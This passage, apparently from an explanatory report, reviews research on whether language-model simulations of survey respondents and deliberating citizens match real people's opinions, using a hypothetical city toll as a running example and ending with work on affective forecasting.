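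The comparison is weaker evidence against simulating answers about the toll than it seems, because a lookup table requires real answers to the same question, and a city that had them would hardly need a simulation. The result shows that demographic personas add nothing where such data exist. It doesn't show whether a model beats the best rule available for a new question. For the toll, that rule might be to use last year's answers about parking charges.

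Ku and colleagues gave the models much more information about each person, using data from 1,206 people surveyed after Taiwan's 2024 elections. The models received each person's answers to 28 questions and five demographic facts, then predicted that person's answers to 14 other questions. The best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, got 52.1% right. Predicting the most common answer for everyone got 46.6% right, and the random forest, trained on about 960 other respondents, got 58.3%.

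Qwen3.5, the best model, reached 52.1% accuracy, 5.5 points above the 46.6% from always guessing the most common answer. That gap is the fairest measure of what the model added, because the prompts included the population's distribution of answers, where a model could read which answer was most common. Ku and colleagues stress that the model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy without training on any respondents, but always guessing the most common answer reaches 80% of it.

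Scores differed widely between topics. The three models averaged 67% on which party would do most for welfare, but only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, where the random forest got 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But hedging should pull answers towards the middle of the scale, and two of the three models gave answers that were more spread out than people's.

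Simulations built from richer material can do better, as Park and colleagues showed with interviews. Suchecki and Florès found the typical result for thin personas in their European data. They estimated the average human answer for each profile and correlated it with the models' answers. The correlation was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, but only 0.44 for real people's own answers. A simulated suburban nurse thus answers more like the typical suburban nurse than most real ones do, so the simulation is useful for estimating an average but nearly useless for predicting what one particular nurse will say.

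### Relations between answers

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), whose approach *Tastes without distinction* builds on, showed early that simulated answers can have good averages but badly misrepresent how personal characteristics relate to opinions. They had ChatGPT 3.5 play 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, 30 times each, and rate how warmly they felt towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, which is a loose standard. They then used regressions to see how personal characteristics predicted the real and simulated ratings. In the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. Using such data, the analyst might tell the council that older residents favour the toll when they oppose it.

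The problem persists in models newer than ChatGPT 3.5. *Tastes without distinction* used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate each of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American arts survey a combined 60 times, producing 554,940 simulated respondents. On average, real respondents liked 24% of the 17 kinds of music they were asked about, while simulated respondents liked between 40% and 46%, depending on which company made the model. Only 19% of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82% of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

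The links between tastes were wrong too. The researchers measured the strength of the link between every pair of genres, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. The average strength was nearly the same in the simulated data (0.25) and the human data (0.26), but the strengths of individual links were almost unrelated across the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.06. For example, the link between liking hip-hop and liking bluegrass was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 in the simulation. The measure doesn't show direction, so the simulated hip-hop fans may have liked bluegrass either more or less than others did. Income barely predicted whether real people liked classical music or jazz, while the simulated rich liked both much more than the simulated poor.

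Chen and colleagues found the same exaggeration in political attitudes. Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Real education groups differed by less than 5 points on whether the state should provide for people or people should provide for themselves, while the simulated groups differed by 74 points. Companies often use such surveys to find which group feels most strongly about an issue. Single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

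Simulations can also understate group differences, so an analyst shouldn't shrink all of them. In Verasight's June test, simulated Democrats and Republicans were both less partisan than real ones. The errors were 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the error for the whole population. One likely reason is that Morris and colleagues estimated each persona's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which can produce combinations that blur the differences between the parties. The direction of the error may therefore depend on how the personas are built.

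All these comparisons cover one or two answers at a time. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole people. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects people who are hard to match, and divided it by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the nearest other real person. A second sample of real people scores 1.00, and a higher score means that the simulated population leaves out some kinds of people.

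| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with linked answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six, corrected question by question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The third row is a deliberately crude baseline. It draws every answer at random from the real distribution for that question, ignoring any link between, say, a person's views on abortion and divorce. All six language models did worse. The bottom row shows the results after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers so that the distribution for every question matched the human one. The models then beat the baseline but not the statistical model, and still fell well short of another human sample. A simulation can thus have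 the right average and spread on every question and still be full of simulated people whose combinations of answers don't occur in real people.

Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash-Lite mostly simulated typical people and missed the unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Generating more simulated people improved coverage only slowly. By a rough extrapolation, three of the models would need at least half a million simulated people to cover the answers of 100 real people as well as another 100 real people would.

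The statistical baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people. The six language models were also mostly small or cheap. The stronger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly better than the crude baseline on the election survey, but worse than the statistical model with linked answers.

Many published checks would miss this failure. One such score compares how answers to different questions correlate across demographic groups. Kumagae and Kaneko's crude rival method scored 0.994 on it, compared with 0.995 for two halves of the human sample scored against each other. The score can't detect the problem because shuffling answers among people within a group doesn't change it.

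### Where simulated answers do well

Some of the favourable evidence is strong. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before seeing the human answers. GPT-4.1 predicted the results of 22 questions from a 2026 survey. Its ranking of the questions by average answer had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking, and for differences between jurisdictions the correlation was 0.88. Using the previous year's answers to the most similar question as the prediction gave only 0.22 and 0.21. These are rank correlations, so they measure whether the model got the order right, not whether its predicted ratings were accurate. The model was worse at predicting which questions would divide people (0.31), and the previous year's most similar question did better (0.43).

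The model ranked averages successfully, which agrees with what Maier and colleagues found for personal care products. A reliable ranking could be enough for an analyst with six versions of the toll to drop the two worst before asking any residents.

Simulated answers come closest to real ones on questions tied to party politics. In Verasight's January test, the errors were 2.5 points for restricting Black Lives Matter protests and 3.8 for interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. Few pollsters have probably asked about the theme park, so simulated people can answer even a new question well if party loyalty predicts the answer. The largest errors came on personal experience and on subjects that don't divide people by party, such as whether someone had received inadequate medical care (30 points) or whether employers respect online degrees (33 points). In the case of the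 toll, a resident's party may predict whether she approves of charging drivers, but it won't predict how much trouble the charge causes her on her way home from a night shift.

Stated opinions are also easier to simulate than choices. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on American opinion questions, 6 on choices between gambles, and −38 on the larger of two sets of moral dilemmas. It scored −19 on predicting how funny people find jokes.

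Claude scored 48 for surveys in Africa, 45 for the European Social Survey and 20 for Latin America, so the models don't simply get worse with distance from the United States. These scores are hard to compare directly, though, because the surveys use different questions. When Hu and colleagues asked the top models about one part of a population instead of the whole, scores fell most for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and least for men and women (1.2 points). They chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

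Minorities aren't always the hardest people to simulate. In Verasight's first experiment, which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, the errors for Black and Hispanic Americans averaged about 15 points, compared with about 4 for the whole population on Trump's approval. But in *Tastes without distinction*, the simulated tastes were slightly less accurate for white, richer and better-educated people. So a city can't assume that a simulation is accurate for its majority and check it only for everyone else.

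### Why the answers go wrong

Researchers have offered several explanations, with evidence of varying strength. Chen and colleagues blame stereotyping, in which the persona determines too much of the answer and simulated people with the same profile come out too alike. In their data, more capable models did not stereotype less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

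Extra context can also make simulated people more alike. When Morris and colleagues added current news to the prompts, the simulated respondents converged on whatever the news summary implied about national opinion. If an analyst adds press coverage of the toll to each persona's prompt, the answers may all repeat that coverage.

Training that favours agreeable answers has better evidence behind it. A base model has only learned to continue text, so developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this further training. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as human disagreement grew and became a loss on the most divided questions. Learning from text rewards a model for covering everything people might say, while the later training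 rewards it for finding one good answer. The later training still helped overall, because models that follow instructions are better at the task.

The same training may explain why models do so badly at simulating unpleasant people. On a questionnaire about manipulating others, even the best models scored below zero. The training could also explain why simulated respondents liked too much music, but *Tastes without distinction* includes no comparison with base models, so that is a guess.

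Some errors come from the layout of the prompt. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options and found that about 10% of the two Claude models' answers to the American survey changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran an identical prompt twice. On the World Values Survey, 14% of Sonnet's answers and 23% of Haiku's changed. Giving the models the same demographic facts in a sentence instead of a list changed about 9% of the American answers. The order of options also affects people's answers, so a shift in the simulated answers is an error only if it differs from the shift in people's answers.

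The last explanation casts doubt on the successes. The General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies are all public, and newspapers and academic papers have reported their results for decades. A model trained on those results can reproduce an average from memory, which doesn't show how well it would predict answers about a toll that nobody has polled. Either memory or strong party loyalty could explain Verasight's pattern of small errors on Trump's approval and large ones on unfamiliar subjects, and the theme park example suggests that loyalty is part of the explanation.

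Asking new questions is the best way to separate memory from prediction. In the preregistered test, one of the 22 questions had been asked in identical form in 2025, and GPT-4.1 reproduced the earlier result. Without that question, the model predicted averages about as well (0.75 instead of 0.71), so memory of that one result can't explain its performance. Chen and colleagues add that memory should help a model predict averages but not individuals, which fits what they found.

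*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, gives reason to doubt that better models alone will make simulated answers match real ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.789, Opus 4.8 scored 0.740 and the newer Opus 5.5 scored 0.606. GPT-6.1 Sol came last of 47 entries with 0.510. The newer models were slightly better at one part of the test, predicting outcomes from the answers, though that difference could be chance. Their answers were narrower and more uniform, which lowered their scores on most of the other parts. No language model predicted a person's answers better than the frequencies of other people's answers did.

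Opus 5.5 also produced Park and colleagues' best results, with interviews and past answers in the prompt. The information in the prompt about each person may therefore matter more than the choice of model. A council that switches models should repeat its checks, because the new model may be worse at this task even if it is better at others.

### What to demand of a fidelity claim

Suppose a company tells the council that its simulated residents are "95% accurate". That could mean that the simulated average was within 5 points of a poll's, that simulated and real averages correlated at 0.95 across many questions, or that the model matched people's answers 95% as often as people repeat their own answers when asked again. Only the first helps the council judge how accurate the simulated average rating of the toll is, and only if the company tested something similar to the toll. Before relying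 on such a claim, the council should ask for the following.

- The result for the kind of match it needs. If it plans to exempt the groups that the toll hurts most, a good citywide average is no evidence that the simulation can identify them.
- A simple baseline and a human ceiling. The baseline might be the most common answer or the result of an older survey, and the ceiling is how closely a second sample of real people would match the first.
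- Questions the model can't have seen answered. The company should deposit its predictions before anyone collects the human answers.
- A similar population and subject. Accuracy on American presidential approval says little about commuters' feelings about a £5 charge.
- A count of failed outputs. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, 85% of a small Llama model's replies were invalid.
- The exact model, the prompts and the number of versions the company tried. Someone who tests 20 prompts on the same survey and reports the best one will overstate how well it works on the next survey.

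The council could also run a small test itself by asking 500 randomly chosen residents ten new questions about local transport and having the company predict the results in advance. With 500 people, each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test can't tell an excellent simulation from a fairly good one. It would still reveal errors as large as the 14.5 points in Verasight's January test.

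## Checking simulated verdicts on policies and simulated deliberation

Most residents don't already have an opinion about a £5 charge that has no exemption for hospital staff and funds a night bus a year later. They form one while reading about the policy, when a single detail can decide it, and they may revise it after arguing with a colleague. A simulated verdict on a policy can therefore fail in ways that a simulated answer to a familiar survey question can't. When the policy changes, the simulated verdict should change about as much as real people's verdict does. If the council wants to know what residents would think after a public debate, the simulated verdict should also respond to arguments as the residents' verdict would.

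### Whether the verdict moves with the policy

The analyst can measure how much a detail matters in the same way as she measured the effect of wording, except that versions A and B now describe different policies. Researchers call this a survey experiment. She then compares the effect on real residents with the effect on simulated ones:

real effect = J(B) − J(A)

simulated effect = S(B) − S(A)

Subtracting removes any error that the two versions share. If the simulated residents are 17 points too favourable to both tolls, the simulated difference between them is still right. So a model that predicts support for the toll poorly could still help the council choose between versions of it.

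A simulation can get the order of several effects right and their size wrong, as in this invented example.

| Change to the toll | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The price falls from £5 to £3 | +4 | +12 |
| Hospital staff no longer pay | +2 | +6 |
| The night bus starts on the same day as the toll | +6 | +18 |

The correlation between the two columns is a perfect 1, yet every simulated effect is three times too large. The council would learn correctly that the bus matters most, but it might also spend heavily on an early bus, expecting to gain 18 points, and gain only 6. Such exaggeration is a real danger because models' answers depend heavily on whatever the text they are given mentions. Anyone who reports a correlation for predicted effects should also report the average error in points, next to the error from predicting no effect.

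When Chidichimo and colleagues varied who had supposedly made a policy argument, Claude's errors in predicting the effect were about twice as large as the average effect. Assuming that the speaker made no difference would have been more accurate.

Simulated verdicts can also change while the policy stays the same. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had six models answer as South Koreans deciding whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors. They then gave the reactors an invented name and left out the date. Support for finishing them fell from 69.5% to 43.2% among GPT-6-luna's simulated citizens, and from 51.4% to 34.1% among Claude Haiku 5.5's. Running GPT-6-luna again with the original name changed its figure by only about 4 points. Real Koreans might also feel differently about reactors they had never heard of, but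 nobody asked them about the renamed reactors, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is an error.

### Simulated citizens as policy evaluators

Several research teams have had simulated citizens rate real policies. In June 2026 the Canadian government published a national AI strategy that promises free AI training for everyone. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) had GPT-5-mini play 3,200 adults, with personas drawn from an international survey of adult skills, and rate 20 policies from the strategy. Each simulated adult gave every policy three ratings from 1 to 6: support for the policy, how much it would improve Canadian adults' AI literacy, and how likely it was to benefit that adult directly.

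Of the support ratings, 99.5% fell in the upper half of the scale, and the share was at least 95% for every policy, so a government can't use these ratings to choose between policies. The other two ratings varied more, with 56.4% in the upper half for personal benefit and 35.9% for AI literacy. Simulated adults who had never used a digital device supported the policies 90.4% of the time but expected to benefit only 12.3% of the time.

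Das and colleagues didn't compare any of these ratings with people's ratings of the same policies. They leave that to future work and don't present the results as estimates of public opinion. In the terms used for the toll, they measured S, and J is unknown. The result about digital devices sounds sensible, but only 48 of the 3,200 personas had never used a device. Each persona's text also said how much the person used digital technology, so the model may simply have applied its own assumptions about people with that level of use.

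The conversations may be more useful than the ratings. The researchers paired simulated adults who rated a policy low on all three scales with others who rated it high, and had them discuss it. There was little argument, since the second speaker began by agreeing with the first in 91.6% of the 1,533 conversations. But one pair pointed out that a payment for attending a training course might cost participants some of their social assistance. An official can check this in the benefit rules, and the answer doesn't depend on how many real Canadians would have thought of it.

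The Dutch study *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) did compare its simulated citizens with real ones. It used a survey in which 1,068 tenants rated, on a five-point scale, how much they cared about the benefits of energy-saving renovations, such as a warmer home, and how much they worried about burdens such as higher rent. The researchers argue that a persona should describe these burdens as the tenant sees them, since a tenant who likes the idea of renovation may still dread the paperwork or a temporary move. One of their personas supports renovation but needs reassurance that the rent won't go up.

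Adding such descriptions raised the share of answers that GPT-3.5-turbo matched exactly from 24.8% to 31.3%. The best model, a small one fine-tuned on some of the survey, reached 37.0%. However, 36.0% of the real answers were a 3, the middle of the scale, so a program that always answered 3 would have done almost as well. It would have been off by an average of about 0.91 points, compared with 0.87 for the best model. Xia and colleagues used old or small models, and a stronger one might beat this baseline by more.

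Despite the paper's title, the human data are about attitudes to renovation. The comparison doesn't cover whether tenants accepted a particular offer with a particular rent increase, or how they liked their homes after the renovation. A housing association that wants to know how many tenants will accept an offer would have to test that separately.

### A real panel and its simulated copy

The most complete check so far uses a deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss the issue and survey them again. South Korea held one in 2017 to help decide whether to resume construction of the reactors Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete. The panel answered before receiving any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day discussion. It recommended resuming construction.

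The organisers published the individual records from the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could build a copy of the panel. For each of six models, they drew 498 real records that matched the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. Each persona included the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their answer about the reactors, which the model had to predict.

The simulated panel then went through the same stages as the real one. Each agent, a copy of the model that plays one persona throughout, first chose a side in private, then read a short summary of each side's case and chose again. Then the agents debated in 83 groups of six. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and added a few sentences. After each round, the agents again chose sides in private. As a control, the researchers repeated the exercise with agents that could see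 only their own earlier contributions.

The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After materials | After discussion | After talking to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
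| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Initial support in the six simulated panels ranged from 29% to 89%, and only Claude Haiku's was statistically indistinguishable from the real panel's. The materials made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors but made five of the six simulated panels less favourable, in one case by 28 points. After the discussion, all six simulated panels had a majority for halting construction, and the closest was 10 points from the real result. Assuming, without any simulation, that the first survey's 57.0% would hold would have given an error of 2.2 points.

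The models did better at telling groups apart. The first survey had 21 comparisons where two real groups, such as men and women or supporters of different parties, clearly differed. The models put the groups in the right order in 17 to 21 of these, though their figures for each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average. Jang and colleagues found much worse results with eight questions about environmental and family policy, where GPT-6-sol got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Their personas had a full life story but no party affiliation, which the models may have needed to order the groups correctly on nuclear power.

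The panel's steady 59% excludes people who were undecided, and their share fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% at the last. Counting everyone, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could answer "undecided", between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, and between 0% and 27% at the end. The undecided share matters to the council as much as the final split. If a third of residents have no view of the toll yet, a forecast that leaves them out misses the people a public debate is most likely to affect.

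### Whether the agents were listening

In the Shin-Kori simulation, agents that talked only to themselves ended within 9 points of those that debated, and for four of the six models they ended closer to the real panel. The pattern was the same on the eight policy questions, where agents changed sides in 41% to 50% of cases when they debated and in 39% to 44% when they never saw another agent's words. Most of the apparent persuasion therefore didn't depend on other agents. They did have some effect, since individual groups differed a little more from their solitary versions than two solitary runs differed from each other.

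In another experiment, Jang and colleagues tested this directly by showing each agent an argument against its current position and varying only the label naming its source. When the argument was labeled as the agent's own last contribution, 93% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides, compared with 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to a named expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. The figures differed among the six models, but in all of them agents were most likely to switch when the argument was labeled as their own. No human group did the same experiment, but people in a discussion presumably change their minds because of what others tell them, a mechanism these simulations mostly lacked.

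Two other models scored some of the debates on policy questions for how well agents justified their views, how respectful they were and how much they responded to each other. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as high on all three as groups in which nearly half the agents did. So the council can't judge a simulated debate about the toll by how thoughtful it sounds.

When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the Shin-Kori panel had recommended resuming construction, yet they ended up on the other side when they played its members. A lack of information about the result therefore doesn't explain the failure. Thin personas better explain at least the wrong starting point, given how much Park and colleagues gained by adding interviews. When the researchers told each agent which side its real counterpart had taken in the first survey, the final figures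 rose to between 43% and 54%. But this worked mainly because agents stuck to the side they were given. Of those that had chosen the opposite side after reading the materials, 88% to 100% went back to the given side.

The simulation was also much less detailed than the real event. Each summary was about 340 Korean characters long, while the real panel had presentations, three days together, moderators and experts to question. The researchers also ran the models without step-by-step reasoning. A fuller simulation might have done better. And because the real panel's split barely changed, this single poll can't show whether the models would have matched a large shift in opinion.

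### A model trained on real deliberation

All of these agents came from ordinary models with a persona in the prompt. An older proposal would train a model on recordings of people deliberating. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wanted a way to settle questions of value that AI developers now mostly decide themselves, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion. Leike (2023), in *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, the Korean translation of his essay on importing society's values, suggests modelling the process on a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. It has four steps:

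1. Collect questions on which reasonable people with the same facts disagree because they value different things.
2. Pay people from many backgrounds to deliberate on them, with an AI assistant to look up facts, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant's contributions, given that person's background text.
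4. For a new question, run copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their conclusions into one answer.

Leike argues for simulation because real assemblies are too slow and expensive to handle the millions of small questions of value that training a chatbot raises. A reasonably representative assembly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. He imagines a button next to each of ChatGPT's answers that lets a user object to it. This would convene a simulated assembly, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the assembly sided with the user, the case could go to a human reviewer. He wants real people to keep making important decisions, and offers the simulation as a cheap approximation for questions that no real assembly would ever get to.

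The outcome depends heavily on how step 4 combines the conclusions. The agents could argue until they find a compromise, or they could vote, but a simple vote tends to override a minority that cares intensely. Quadratic voting would give each agent a budget of credits and charge it the square of the number of votes it casts on a question, so three votes would cost nine credits. A minority can then win on the few questions that matter most to it. A black market in votes could undermine this system among real people, but a simulation can prevent agents from trading. Leike recommends repeating each deliberation with other participants and other voting rules to see whether the answer stays the same.

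Leike also considers how to tell whether the model is any good. Participants could rate how well it represents them, but the most relevant measure, and the most expensive, is whether a simulated assembly reaches the same decision as a real one. The Shin-Kori test made this comparison, but with untrained agents, so their failure doesn't show that agents trained on recorded deliberation would fail too. The failure does weaken one advantage Leike claims, that anyone can read the transcript and check whether it represents their views. Readers can check that an argument appears, but they can't tell from the text whether it influenced the outcome. Leike lists getting simulated people to change their minds realistically as an unsolved technical problem.

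### Predicting consent and getting it

Even a simulation that always predicted the result of a citizens' assembly correctly would not give the council residents' consent to the toll. Consent is an act that changes what others may do to the person who gives it. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, as long as the patient is awake. The patient's agreement counts partly because she could have refused, and nobody in the simulated assembly can refuse on a resident's behalf.

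Taking part also gives residents powers that a forecast doesn't. They can reject the question, demand an exemption in return for their support, or remind the council next year of what it promised them. If the toll goes badly, they can hold accountable the people who decided on it. Leike concedes that when a simulated assembly makes a bad decision, there is nobody to blame and all anyone can do is fix the system. Most people also can't inspect the technology that is meant to represent them, so they would have to trust whoever runs it.

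The objection is weaker where nobody would have consulted people anyway. No assembly will ever debate the exact wording of one chatbot reply, and a developer that uses a simulated assembly at least considers more views than those of its own staff. Similarly, the surgeon may act on her best guess about what an unconscious patient would want. The council has no such excuse, because its residents are available and it can afford to hold a vote or an assembly on the toll.

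Simulation can still help a city prepare for a real assembly. A new moderator could practise calming a simulated argument about the toll and see how the participants respond. Organisers could look for objections that their briefing leaves out. In an emergency, such as an epidemic with new travel restrictions, officials could generate a first draft of the main trade-offs within minutes and send it to the communities affected. Within three days, those communities might manage to comment on a draft but not to organise a deliberation. In all these uses, people decide what to do with the output, so it has to be informative but doesn't have to match the population's opinions. GPT-6-sol's agents gave 2.3 distinct reasons each in their first turn and 4.1 by the end of the debate, though Jang and colleagues had no human data to show whether those are the reasons real people care about.

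Simulated participants call for more caution when they stand in for an absent group. If no night-shift workers come to the assembly, a simulated night-shift nurse may raise a problem that nobody else would have thought of, but the organisers may also treat the simulation as a reason not to look for a real night-shift worker.

### Acting out life under a policy

Because a one-page description leaves out so much, an analyst might have the agents live under the policy before judging it. The simulated nurse could write a diary entry for each of twelve months under the toll and then rate it. That rating may look like an estimate of E, the verdict of people who live with the toll, because it follows a simulated year.

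But the model wrote the year's diary from the page about the toll, the persona and its existing assumptions about tolls. If it wrongly predicts that drivers will stay angry, the nurse will still be angry in December. Nothing from an actual city with a toll enters the process, so the diary is a longer description, and the final rating is a judgement of that description. The diary may still be a better description than the original page, because writing out each month could bring up consequences that a quick answer overlooks, such as the yearly total or the months before the night bus starts. However, every added detail can also be wrong, and later entries build on earlier ones.

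A simulation of German drivers illustrates the problem. For *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026), Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues surveyed 514 Germans in summer 2025 about ending the sale of new petrol and diesel cars. They turned each respondent into a persona with 57 attributes. Every agent started with its real counterpart's answer on a scale from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o mini updated the answers over 16 simulated quarters, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028. Each quarter, an agent received its own recent answers and the current level of support among the other agents, in its state and nationally. Some runs added invented news, such as a bonus for scrapping old cars or a sharp rise in electricity prices.

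Support climbed steadily even with no news, and many agents who began in the middle of the scale finished at 6. The final distribution also depended on whether the prompt was in German or English, and on whether the summary at the top of the persona emphasised climate concern. One English-language agent stayed at 6 throughout with the climate summary, but dropped to 4 in the third quarter with a neutral one.

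The rise could have several causes unrelated to how Germans would react. Each round showed the agents how many others were in favour, which could have turned a slight leaning in the model into a trend. The question also changed, from how far people would vote for a party that supports such policies in the survey to how strongly they support the policy itself in the published prompt, and it is easier to support a policy than to change one's vote over it.

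The only human data this simulation uses are the answers it started from. Torkayesh and colleagues did not check any later quarter against real opinion, and they caution against reading the results as a forecast of what citizens will believe. Some of those quarters have now passed, so a new survey of the same 514 people could test the first part of the simulated path.

If a simulation passed such a check, its results could count as evidence. Agents might live through a simulated year of tolls in several cities and then rate the tolls. If their ratings were close to those of the cities' real drivers, and closer than the ratings the same model gives after reading a single page, the council would have a reason to run the longer simulation for its own toll.

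## How people misjudge the way an outcome will feel

Even if the analyst solves every problem described so far, and her simulated residents give exactly the ratings that real residents would, she may not learn how the toll will feel. If she asked how satisfied they expect to be after a year of it, she knows only what real residents expect, and they may turn out to feel differently. For about three decades, psychologists have compared people's predictions of their feelings with what the same people, or others like them, report later.

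### Predict, live through it, report

Most studies of affective forecasting compare how people predict they will feel after an event with how people say they feel once it has happened, using the same scale. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 194 students who had never been through a romantic break-up how happy they would be two months after one. The students predicted an average of 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had been through a break-up in the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42, about the same as the 5.27 that the forecasters gave for their current happiness.

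Psychologists call this the impact bias, an overestimate of how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Even in that study, it didn't appear in every comparison. Students without a partner predicted that their happiness would be 5.79 six months into a new relationship, and students who had been in one for up to six months reported 5.91.

Comparing one group's forecasts with another group's reports is quick, but the groups may differ. As Gilbert and colleagues point out, the students who had never had a break-up may have clung to their partners because they would take a break-up hardest. A city that compares its residents' forecasts with reports from another city's drivers runs the same risk. Following the same people from forecast to experience avoids this problem, but it takes longer and some of them drop out.

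Researchers also measure accuracy in two ways. Absolute accuracy is how close a forecast comes to the later rating. Relative accuracy is whether higher forecasts go with higher later ratings, usually expressed as a correlation. If three residents predict satisfaction of 20, 40 and 60 with the toll and later report 50, 60 and 70, their forecasts were too low by 30, 20 and 10 points, yet the correlation is a perfect 1. The experience gap, J − E, is the average of these errors, counting underestimates as negative, so here it is −20.

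*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling (2012) found people's forecasts of their feelings tend to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. Relative accuracy is enough for a council to predict whom a toll will upset most, but not whether residents will be content.

### Why forecasts miss

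One cause of the impact bias is focalism, in which people thinking about a future event forget how much else will be going on. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this in *Focalism* (2000) with 27 football fans at the University of Virginia. About two months before a game, the fans predicted how happy they would be in general on the days after it. Some first filled in a "diary" of a coming Monday, estimating the hours they would spend on classes, meals, studying and other activities.

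Fans who had not filled in the diary predicted that a win would leave them 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a nine-point scale, but after their team won they were 0.14 below it. Fans who had filled in the diary predicted a rise of only 0.08 and ended up 0.54 below. With so few people, the difference in accuracy between the groups could be chance, but the diary also made forecasts less extreme in an earlier study of 88 fans. In another study, fans listed what had been on their minds on the Monday or Tuesday after a game, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

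Describing the nurse's whole day, with the toll as one small part of it, should work much as the diary did. The diary changed the forecasts without adding any new facts about football.

The focusing illusion is nearly the same error, and it also affects how people judge other people's lives. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022) reports figures from the classic demonstration by Schkade and Kahneman (1998). People in California and the American Midwest were almost equally satisfied with their lives, at about 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, but both groups predicted that Californians would be about 0.6 points more satisfied. Californians did like their weather better, so people had noticed a real difference but given it too much weight.

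Comparisons make this worse, because they draw attention to whatever differs between the options. Coleman describes a study of students who were about to be assigned at random to a dormitory for three years. They expected their happiness to depend more on the building, which varied a lot between dormitories, than on social life, which varied less. Yet when the researchers asked them directly, the same students said social life mattered more. Residents who compare a £3 toll with a £5 toll may likewise overrate how much the £2 difference will matter to them.

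People also underestimate their ability to recover. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "psychological immune system" for the excuses and reinterpretations that make bad news hurt less, and "immune neglect" for the failure to anticipate their effect. In their experiment, 91 women applied for a $25 job rating products by answering questions into a microphone. Half believed that a single business student would decide, based on barely relevant questions. The others expected a fairer process, in which three students would reject them only if all three independently agreed. Every applicant then received a rejection letter.

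Those who made forecasts expected to feel about two points worse on a ten-point scale, both immediately and ten minutes later, whichever process they faced. But ten minutes after the letter, the women rejected by the lone student were back at their starting level, while those rejected by the panel were still 1.26 points below it. One ill-informed stranger's opinion is easy to dismiss, but the applicants hadn't foreseen that this would help. The evidence that they felt less bad than expected is strong, but the evidence for the exact pattern over time is weaker, since the statistical test of the whole pattern was not significant.

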